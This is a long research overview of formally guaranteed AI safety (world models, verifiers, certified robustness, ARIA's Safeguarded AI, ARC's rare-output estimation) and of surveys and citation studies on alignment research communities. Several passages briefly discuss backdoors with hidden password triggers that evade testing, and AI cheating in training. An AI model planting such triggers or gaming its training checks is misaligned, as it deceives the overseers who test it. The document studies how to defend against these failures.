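A manager choosing between the two warehouse robots would like a proof that one of them will always deliver to the right door. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that developers of powerful AI should have to supply roughly this kind of evidence. It describes a family of methods for giving an AI system a numerical safety guarantee.

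Advocates of formal guarantees think that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that testers have almost no chance of finding. A good test record can also go out of date. A self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate, but other drivers may notice how cautious it is and start driving more aggressively around it.

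### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal requires a world model, which describes mathematically what could happen after any action the AI takes. The model has to cover every future effect that matters for safety, and where it can't be exact, it should allow too many possibilities rather than too few. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of serious harm. The verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

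For the robot, suppose the world model lists ten loading situations, each with the lamp lit over one door or the other, and the specification is that every parcel goes to the lit door. The verifier can run the robot in all twenty cases. If the robot passes them all, that proves it meets the specification within the model, which contains no other cases. But the proof does not cover an evening when both lamps fail, unless someone included that case in the model.

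Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Weak end | Middle | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can read | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a specification that must hold in every possible world |
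| Specification (levels 0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can stop after a finite time and report how much of the range of possible inputs it has not yet covered. A developer can mix levels within one system, for example by modeling the sensors strictly and the people nearby more loosely.

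### What one guarantee covers

Researchers have the most experience with guarantees for neural networks in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network misclassify it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works for any classifier. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, asks the network to classify them all and reports the commonest answer. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the commonest answer with probability p, no change to the picture smaller than

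σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the reported answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies of the picture that the network classifies correctly from those it doesn't. Since 99% of the copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the original picture, and an attacker has to move the picture that far before half the copies cross it. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement is easier to attack. The proof does not depend on what is inside the network, so it holds for networks of any size.

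The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing one of them from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, which is inside the radius. Raising all of them by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is a change of size √150,528/255 = 1.52, which is outside it, although nobody could see the difference. The smoothed classifier would very probably still give the same answer, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also rarely covers rotating the picture or shifting it sideways, because this usually changes many values by a large amount. It guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, not that the answer is right. A network that mistakes a cat for a dog in 99% of the noisy copies gets the same radius as one that recognises the cat in 99% of them.

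In 2019 the method could certify correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 using the same theorem. They improved the engineering by putting a ready-made noise-removal network in front of a ready-made classifier.

The accuracy that researchers can prove a network will keep under attack is still well below the accuracy they measure in tests. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, they often let an attacker change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that still classified about 74% of pictures correctly under a standard set of attacks. The best certified figures published by then were around 40%, for other networks designed to make proof easier. A new attack could lower the tested figure but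 not the certified one.

### Modelling the physical world

According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the proposal, the two most substantive critics are Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an engineer at Anthropic. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says one proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

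Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include a margin for its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe for n real steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. An AI that adjusts a power grid once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year, so 99% confidence in a safe year requires an ε below about one in 52 million. Observation alone could hardly establish that, since supporting the figure with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an error. Engineers would have to derive the bound from what they know about the grid, which is easier for cables and transformers than for the people who use the electricity.

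They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can plan reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a capable planner can correct its mistakes as it goes along, and whatever model it uses may be encoded in its parameters in a form no auditor can read. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that people can dispute them.

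Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it can be both readable and accurate, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. But if the set includes a listener who might do anything after hearing any sentence, no chatbot that speaks can be proved harmless. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a suitable set for human psychology. Another comment there called it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible.

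Dickson had also described advocates as promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme in this area, answered that the specification can be about probabilities, so the approach does not depend on eliminating failure. This correction is fair, but someone still has to work out the probabilities.

Engineers object to formal guarantees for closed systems that people have designed, such as programs or circuits, mainly because of the effort proofs require. They object in principle to guarantees about the open world, because a proof is about a model of the world and cannot establish that the model is right.

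### Specifying harm

Suppose a company wants a guarantee that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The company could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Dalrymple and colleagues raise these problems themselves and add that any measurable stand-in for harm is subject to Goodhart's law.

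Proponents of formal guarantees respond partly by not requiring a specification to capture safety exactly. It can be stricter than safety requires, for example by ruling out any incentive for the AI to influence the outside world. It can also cover a single property that is easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. Proponents also require that a specification can be satisfied completely, so that the AI has no reason to pursue a score without limit. This removes one cause of over-optimisation, but a plan can still do harm while completely satisfying a badly written specification.

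Dalrymple and colleagues also say that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty of writing one is not unique to their approach. This is only partly true. Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback need people's judgements of examples, which are much easier to get than a definition of harm, but this training provides no guarantee.

With enough effort, people can write specifications for narrow properties. The objection to specifying harm in general is one of principle, because more computing power will not determine what people mean by "harm."

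### The size of modern networks

A large language model has billions of parameters or more, and proofs about a network quickly get harder as the network grows. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that even for a simple type of network, checking whether any permitted input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

One reply is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes a toy example in *Provably Safe AI*. After a network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. However, addition needs only a short program, and nobody knows whether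 a short program that people could verify would be able to hold a conversation.

A more promising reply is to verify the network's output instead of the network. If an AI writes a program and a proof that the program is correct, the verifier needs to check only those two things. The AI's size and opacity then don't prevent verification, and the objection about size becomes one about the resources required. But for many outputs, including most advice, there is nothing to prove, so the objection about specifications still applies.

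Steve Omohundro, another co-author, accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He agreed that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they are hard to apply. But he expects much more powerful adversaries over the next decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of course

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has backed the approach since 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, first author of the proposal, was the programme's original director. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its actions. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop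 safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams would work on guarantees for practical uses.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and that future models would therefore probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Applications were about to close, and he thought he would probably have selected nobody. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that part to tools for modelling and proof.

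ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple had been blunter in January, saying in remarks reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and mitigate the damage.

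The results so far are mostly groundwork. ARIA asked its theorists for a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI could write world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of these theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory, while others continue. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. The projects' targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

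The 2024 paper proposed guarantees about what an AI system does in the world, while most of the new projects seek guarantees about software and hardware, which AI may help to build. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. ARIA does not say that the critics influenced its decision, but it has moved to the area where their objections are weakest.

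### Cheaper proofs and the remaining specifications

Formally verified software works, but verifying it used to take an enormous amount of labour. Between 2012 and 2017, a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software for a manned helicopter that expert attackers could not break. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* puts the work of verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person-year. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. At the seL4 rate, proving the result correct would take about 46 person-years.

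AI is likely to bring this cost down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. Metz reports in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and several start-ups hope to apply the same techniques to software. They use Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. Dalrymple points out that proofs also make it harder for an AI to cheat in training, because a proof has to cover every case, including those that a list of tests might miss.

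AI can also search for certificates, which are compact evidence that is hard to find but much easier to check. For the warehouse robot, a certificate could be a formula for the remaining distance to the lit door, with a proof that each move reduces that distance by at least a centimetre. A robot that starts 20 metres away must then arrive within 2,000 moves. Nobody could write such a formula by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, but an AI might learn one.

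Making proofs easy to produce does not ensure that they prove the right property. Suppose a programmer asks for verified code that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept the proof. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the specification does not limit how long the program runs or prevent it from sending the list to someone else.

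Metz notes that someone must write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. Ammann expects that as proofs become more common, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is funding tools that help people write and inspect both. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases where two drafts conflict. A person still has to decide which draft is right, which has always been the difficult part of specifying a property like harm.

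### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, is looking for a method between testing and proof. Its researchers want to estimate how often a network will do something by analysing the network's structure, without proving that the estimate is right. They call the reasoning behind such an estimate a heuristic argument. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Researchers start by treating quantities as unrelated and revise the estimate whenever they find a connection.

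Suppose a network gives a dangerous answer only when two of its internal units are both highly active, and each is highly active for one input in a thousand. An analyst who assumes the units are independent would estimate the chance of a dangerous answer at one in a million. If the analyst then notices that both units respond to the same word, the estimate might rise to one in two thousand. Overlooking such a connection can therefore make the estimate badly wrong, which cannot happen with a valid proof.

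Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested methods of this general kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight precisely defined ways of generating random input text. Each method had to estimate the probability that a model's preferred next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities, which they measured by running about four billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only the computing time of about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, a one-in-a-billion token would appear 0.00007 times on average, so counting would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

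They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects for favouring those inputs. If the search makes the token 10,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. Activation extrapolation runs ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to the network's internal activity or its output scores, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the token. Both approaches beat simple counting, and importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation.

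ARC would have preferred a different result, because importance sampling still has to find inputs that cause the behaviour. If the trigger is a secret password, the search will fail. A method that analysed the network's structure might detect that the network compares its input with a hidden password, and estimate the probability of a match without knowing the password. However, the estimate would apply only to random inputs, and an attacker who knew the password could trigger the behaviour every time.

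Estimating low probabilities matters because a widely used model handles far more inputs than anyone can test. With a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. Wu and Hilton also suggest, but did not test, training models to lower the estimated probability of a bad output, which could reduce failures that testers have never seen.

ARC has since adopted a goal that is easier to test, which is that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from running random inputs for the same computing time. Its researchers have made the most progress with very wide networks whose parameters are still random, by approximating how activity is distributed in each layer. Trained networks are harder because training creates dependencies that the presumption of independence does not account for. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo, a collection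 of tiny trained networks, as a challenge to other researchers. ARC could not yet fully explain how one of them works, though it has only 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

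## What surveys, interviews and citation studies show about the two communities

A fairly small number of people produced the work on debate, reward over-optimisation and learning coefficients, and many of them are unusual in reading both theoretical and empirical research. Surveys, interviews and counts of papers cover more of the field. They all indicate that theory has become a small and not very popular part of AI safety research, but they provide little evidence about how often theorists and experimenters use each other's results.

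### Which research looks promising

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated research directions from very unpromising to very promising, then predicted how the community would rate them.

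According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents were most excited about interpretability and evaluations, which are tests of what models can do and tend to do. Practical work such as fine-tuning models and preventing deception came next, followed by plans to have AI systems solve alignment themselves. A group that included theory, provably safe designs and corrigibility came last. Respondents predicted this ranking well, so the low standing of theory seems to be common knowledge in the field. They were much worse at predicting some of their colleagues' other views. For example, they expected the community to see alignment research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible, but it mostly did not.

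The same respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the range of plausible approaches. These doubts are consistent with rating theory last. In Kitcher's example, all the chemists thought crystallography was the more promising method, but it was still worth having someone work on the neglected one. Some respondents wanted more cognitive psychology, neuroscience and behavioural science, so the gaps they had in mind were not necessarily theoretical. AE Studio concluded that neglected approaches deserve more support. It has a stake in that conclusion, because it pursues such approaches itself and says most of them would fall under theory.

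One reader gave up on AE Studio's questionnaire because it was too long, and suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that it took about 15 minutes, that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and that about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Recruiting on LessWrong, where theorists often post, should have favoured theory if it had any effect. Nobody in the sample named MIRI as an employer, but some people named no employer. A commenter from the training programme MATS added that its applicants and prospective mentors for summer 2024 also ranked theory last. This supports the survey's ranking, although its respondents probably overlap with the MATS group.

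AE Studio also found that respondents who cared less about distant rewards rated theory slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.19, and suggested that these respondents feel less urgency about alignment. This is weak evidence, because the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in ratings and a survey with so many questions will produce some correlations of this size by chance.

Interviews give a better idea of why people have turned away from theory. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing them for seniority, variety of background and opinion, and being easy to reach. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments about AI risk, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Four said its research had been too theoretical, though they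 mostly meant past research. These numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview.

The complaints about arguments and about research are separate, since someone can doubt Bostrom's picture of a reward-maximising AI and still find a theorem about reward models useful. Some of the critics had done theory themselves. Alex Turner, who had formalised the claim that most goals favour seeking power, told McLean that Bostrom was wrong to treat reward-seeking as an inherent result of reinforcement learning. Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected "theory-only projects" to fail, including parts of singular learning theory. He co-wrote the theorems on heavy-tailed rewards, but that paper also tested real reward models.

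In an interview, Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's earlier choice of methods. He pointed out that researchers then had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. If he is right, theory could have lost its standing even if no particular theory failed. But his account is slightly oversimplified, because the researchers who studied debate in 2019 also lacked suitable models and ran experiments on people instead.

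Nobody from MIRI took part in McLean's study, which is its main weakness. McLean invited some MIRI staff, but none were available, and nobody in the sample held similar views. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what critics of theory object to, but not of how common their view is.

### Whom organisations want to hire

What organisations hire for may differ from what researchers praise in surveys. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, on condition of anonymity, to learn what kinds of people safety teams needed. The interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. The team sorted researchers into three types.

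Connectors link theoretical understanding to current experiments. They usually know how to run experiments, but they choose them based on a broader theory. The examples given are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Iterators, such as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, are strong experimenters who learn quickly from each result and move on to the next test. Amplifiers know enough about the research to be useful in it but are best at managing people and projects.

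| Who was hiring or funding | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at the leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors |

Few organisations wanted another connector, although most would make an exception for someone with a strong record. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good. University researchers also mainly wanted iterators, but they valued connectors more than companies and small organisations did, especially connectors who could relate current language models to older work on AI.

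Demand for connectors can be low even if they contribute a lot. As yams and colleagues explain, a small organisation usually forms around one connector's idea. A connector who founds a group of ten creates nine jobs for other people, even if all the group's work depends on the founder. Connectors also take a long time to train. They learn mostly by arguing with experts, who have little time, and they produce few results while learning. An inexperienced iterator can be useful almost immediately on somebody else's project. A programme that has to show results within months will therefore find it easier to train iterators, whichever type the field needs more.

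None of the study's types describes a mathematician who never runs experiments. Such a person would have to count as an extreme connector, and the table suggests that few employers are looking for one. The study doesn't report how many interviewees held each opinion, so it is hard to tell a strong consensus from a slight majority. MATS also trains people for these jobs, and it wanted to know whom employers would hire rather than what research would be most valuable.

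In a late-2025 follow-up, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would take over much of the daily work of running experiments. Interviewees said that experienced engineers already got more out of AI tools than beginners, who tended to accept badly designed code.

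MATS changed its definition of connectors between the two studies, so they do not show that demand for links between theory and experiment is growing. In the follow-up, connectors are people who create entirely new research paradigms, which someone could do by inventing a new kind of experiment without drawing on formal theory. The forecast is also untested. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, the reply was that MATS had not specifically assessed this, and the 2024 interviewees had disagreed about what the field would need later.

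### Counting papers and people

Arb Research's review of 2025 covers what people published, rather than the opinions that surveys record. It has about 70 entries, called agendas, each covering a group of related papers and posts. The totals below count the outputs under each main heading, excluding the separate entries for companies.

| Heading, in plain terms | Agendas | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
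| Shaping and controlling models from outside | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Studying and changing the inside of models | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Several AIs, or AI and society | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to align AI | 5 | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

The theory heading leaves out much formal work. Singular learning theory is listed under the study of model internals, debate under using AI to align AI, and guaranteed safe AI under safety by construction. Moving all 25 outputs from those three agendas into theory would raise theory's share from 8% to 12%. The 12% is probably too high, because some of the 25 are experiments.

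Arb Research also labels most agendas by general approach, but these labels do not separate theory from engineering either. It labels both agent foundations and the reverse-engineering of neural networks "cognitive". It uses "maths / philosophy" for only a few agendas, such as formal models of how future AI might behave.

According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for everything by about 120 safety researchers. They also went through the Alignment Forum and other sources, used a language model to discard irrelevant links, and checked the rest by hand. This search could easily miss a theorem that matters for safety but does not use these terms. The same work can appear under more than one agenda, and a short forum post counts as much as a long paper.

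The estimates of staff are looser still. Eight of the nine theory agendas have one, and these add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers. Reverse-engineering alone is listed at 100 to 200. In a comment on the previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, the leader of the agent foundations group Dovetail corrected the estimate for his group from "1-10" to 2. If many of the small groups are near the bottom of their ranges, theory has far fewer people than the midpoints suggest.

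*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a separate count with similar results, estimated that technical AI safety research had about 300 full-time staff in 2022. By 2025, the field's three largest categories were language-model safety, interpretability and a mixed group of mostly experimental work. One reader thought the analysis had missed dozens of organisations, but those would have to be mostly theoretical to change which categories were largest.

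In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues used a program to group alignment texts by the similarity of their content, and found several subfields growing in parallel. This avoids relying on a reviewer's categories, but it can group together texts that use completely different methods, because a proof about reward hacking and an experiment on it may share most of their vocabulary. The groups can show which topics are close together, but not whether an experimenter used the proof.

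### Studies of other divisions

Several studies whose titles sound relevant are about other divisions in AI research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI about how well they knew various technical terms. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship.

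Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure for scalable oversight was 58%. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or very well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Safety researchers knew these terms better but were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning terms on the list.

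Field's survey compares AI safety with the rest of machine learning rather than theorists with engineers, even though Field calls the safety terms "theoretical" and the others "empirical". One of the "empirical" terms is empirical risk minimisation, a central concept of learning theory that means choosing whichever rule makes the fewest errors on the training data. Scalable oversight, one of the "theoretical" terms, includes large training experiments such as the one on debate at Google DeepMind.

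The comparison also includes few safety researchers, apparently only seven, since all nine average scores that Field reports for their beliefs are multiples of one-seventh. They were more inclined than academics to think that existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, scoring 3.57 out of 5 against 2.40, a difference that would be interesting if it held up in a larger sample. Prosaic alignment rests on that belief, and the belief may help explain why so much safety research now consists of experiments on current models.

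Field suggests that some experts are sceptical about AI risk because they do not know the literature. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms, too. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, and their opinions hardly changed, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

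The largest study is about the division between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, and mapped which researchers had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

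The 83.1% figure seems to describe only authors who had stayed on one side, not those who work on both. The network contains 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them count as mixed because their papers used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own group. These percentages are consistent with the 83.1% figure if mixed authors are left out. For every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, there would then be about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the two groups, so 177 out of 213, or 83.1%, would be within a group.

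The separation among those authors is real, since pairing them at random would keep only about 51% of collaborations within a group. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors.

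Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how the AI safety community publishes its work, uses online forums, and decides whom to trust. These publishing habits affect paper counts, because a study limited to conferences, like Roytburg and Miller's, would miss much of agent foundations.

### How to measure the exchange directly

None of these studies measures how much formal theorists and empirical engineers use each other's results. Co-authorship would be a poor measure because it would miss cases like Kwa and colleagues' generalisation of a formula from the appendix to Gao's paper, which didn't require writing a paper with Gao. Citations would capture that kind of exchange, provided someone checked what each citation was for.

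A suitable study could begin with the works in the three annual reviews, which had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The researchers would remove duplicates and add the AI safety works that the remaining works cite, going back to 2016. They would have to include forum posts and preprints, or they would miss many of the theorists.

Two readers who did not know the authors' names would then classify each work by what supports its main claims. A work would count as theory if its claims rested on definitions, proofs or mathematical models, and as engineering if they rested on measurements of trained systems. It would count as both if removing either kind of support would leave a main claim unsupported. Other works, such as policy proposals, would count as neither. Under this rule, the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable rewards is theory. Gao's study of over-optimisation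 is engineering because its formulas summarise measurements. The paper by Aouad and colleagues is both because it proves a bound and tests it. The readers would publish how often they disagreed, and the analysis would keep people who did both kinds of work.

The study would also need a baseline, because one group is much larger than the other. If one researcher in ten were a theorist and everyone chose partners at random, 82% of pairs would still be within a group. A figure like Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% would then show almost no separation. For citations, the natural baseline is each group's share of earlier works. If 10% of the works available to cite are theory but only 4% of experimenters' citations go to theory, experimenters cite theory 0.4 times as often as they would at random. If 85% of the available works are experimental and 60% of theorists' citations go to them, theorists cite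 experimental work 0.71 times as often as they would at random. In this invented example, theorists pay more attention to experiments than experimenters do to theory. The raw percentages alone would not establish this.

The readers would next grade 400 randomly chosen citations in each direction. A mention in a list would get the lowest grade, and a borrowed concept or motivation would get the middle one. The highest would go to specific use, such as testing a prediction, extending a theorem or reusing data. With 400 citations in each direction, the margin of error for each grade's share would be at most about five percentage points.

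A citation study would still miss ideas that people absorb without naming a source, and work that companies do not publish. Interviewers could find some of both by asking company engineers which choices in a recent project they made because of a theoretical result, and what they would have done without it.

In the work on over-optimisation, experimenters mostly took concepts from theory, while theorists made specific use of measurements. If that pattern is typical, experimenters' citations of theory should fall mostly in the middle grade, and theorists' citations of experiments mostly in the highest. If nearly all citations in both directions turn out to be mentions in lists, the exchange over reward models was an exception.

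## Programmes and proposals for exchange between the communities

Several organisations already fund efforts to get theorists and experimenters to use each other's results, though nobody has measured how much they do. Two ideas from the study of science are useful for judging these efforts. One explains how people who disagree about fundamentals can still work together, and the other explains why sharing results quickly can make a community do worse.

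### Trading zones and premature agreement

In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison studied how physicists who build detectors work with physicists who write theories, although they often disagree about what counts as a good argument. He compared them to two peoples who barter. They can agree to swap fish for baskets without agreeing on what either item is worth at home, and they need only a small shared vocabulary to do it. Galison called such a setting a trading zone.

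One of his examples is American radar research during the Second World War. The theorist Julian Schwinger could use the equations of electromagnetism to calculate how microwaves behave in a metal pipe, but the engineers wanted to know what a bend in the pipe would do to their equipment. Schwinger learned to summarise his calculations as an equivalent circuit, a few numbers that relate what goes in to what comes out. The engineers could use those numbers without following the field theory.

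The KL divergence serves a similar purpose in research on over-optimisation. Engineers limit it during training and theorists prove theorems about it, and neither group has had to accept the other's view of what makes AI safe.

A shared language also makes communication faster, which can do harm, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed in models published in 2007 and 2010. In these models, scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one they have to try out. Each uses whichever method looks better at the time and shares the results with some of the others. An unlucky run can make the better method look worse. If everyone hears about it, everyone switches, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Communities in which each scientist heard from only a few others learned more slowly but ended up with the better method more often.

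Suppose, for example, that an established method works half the time and a new one 60% of the time. Ten researchers know only that the new method's rate is either 60% or 40%, and they think 60% is twice as likely. Each success multiplies those odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so a researcher who sees two more failures than successes gives up on the new method, because the odds have fallen to 2/1.5² = 0.89. If all ten try the method once and pool their results, there is a 17% chance that at least six trials fail and they all give up together. If they work alone and keep trying, each has a 44% chance of giving up eventually, but the chance that all ten do is only 0.03%. Somebody nearly always continues with the better method and can persuade the rest later, though four or five of the ten will have gone back to the worse one by then.

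In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the effect appears mainly when a problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ little and there is little data. AI safety may well fit this description, but nobody can quantify it. Zollman also found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as isolation, because people with strong initial opinions keep testing an unpopular method even when they hear everyone's results. A field may therefore benefit from a few theorists who persist after a bad review. But people who are both stubborn and isolated stay divided for too long.

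AI safety researchers communicate very quickly with one another. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and who often post their findings online without waiting for peer review. The article attributes the concentration of research in a few clusters to this closeness, as Zollman's model would predict. It also reports a complaint from academic researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing published methods. The field may therefore communicate too much internally and too little with other disciplines.

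### The Alignment Project

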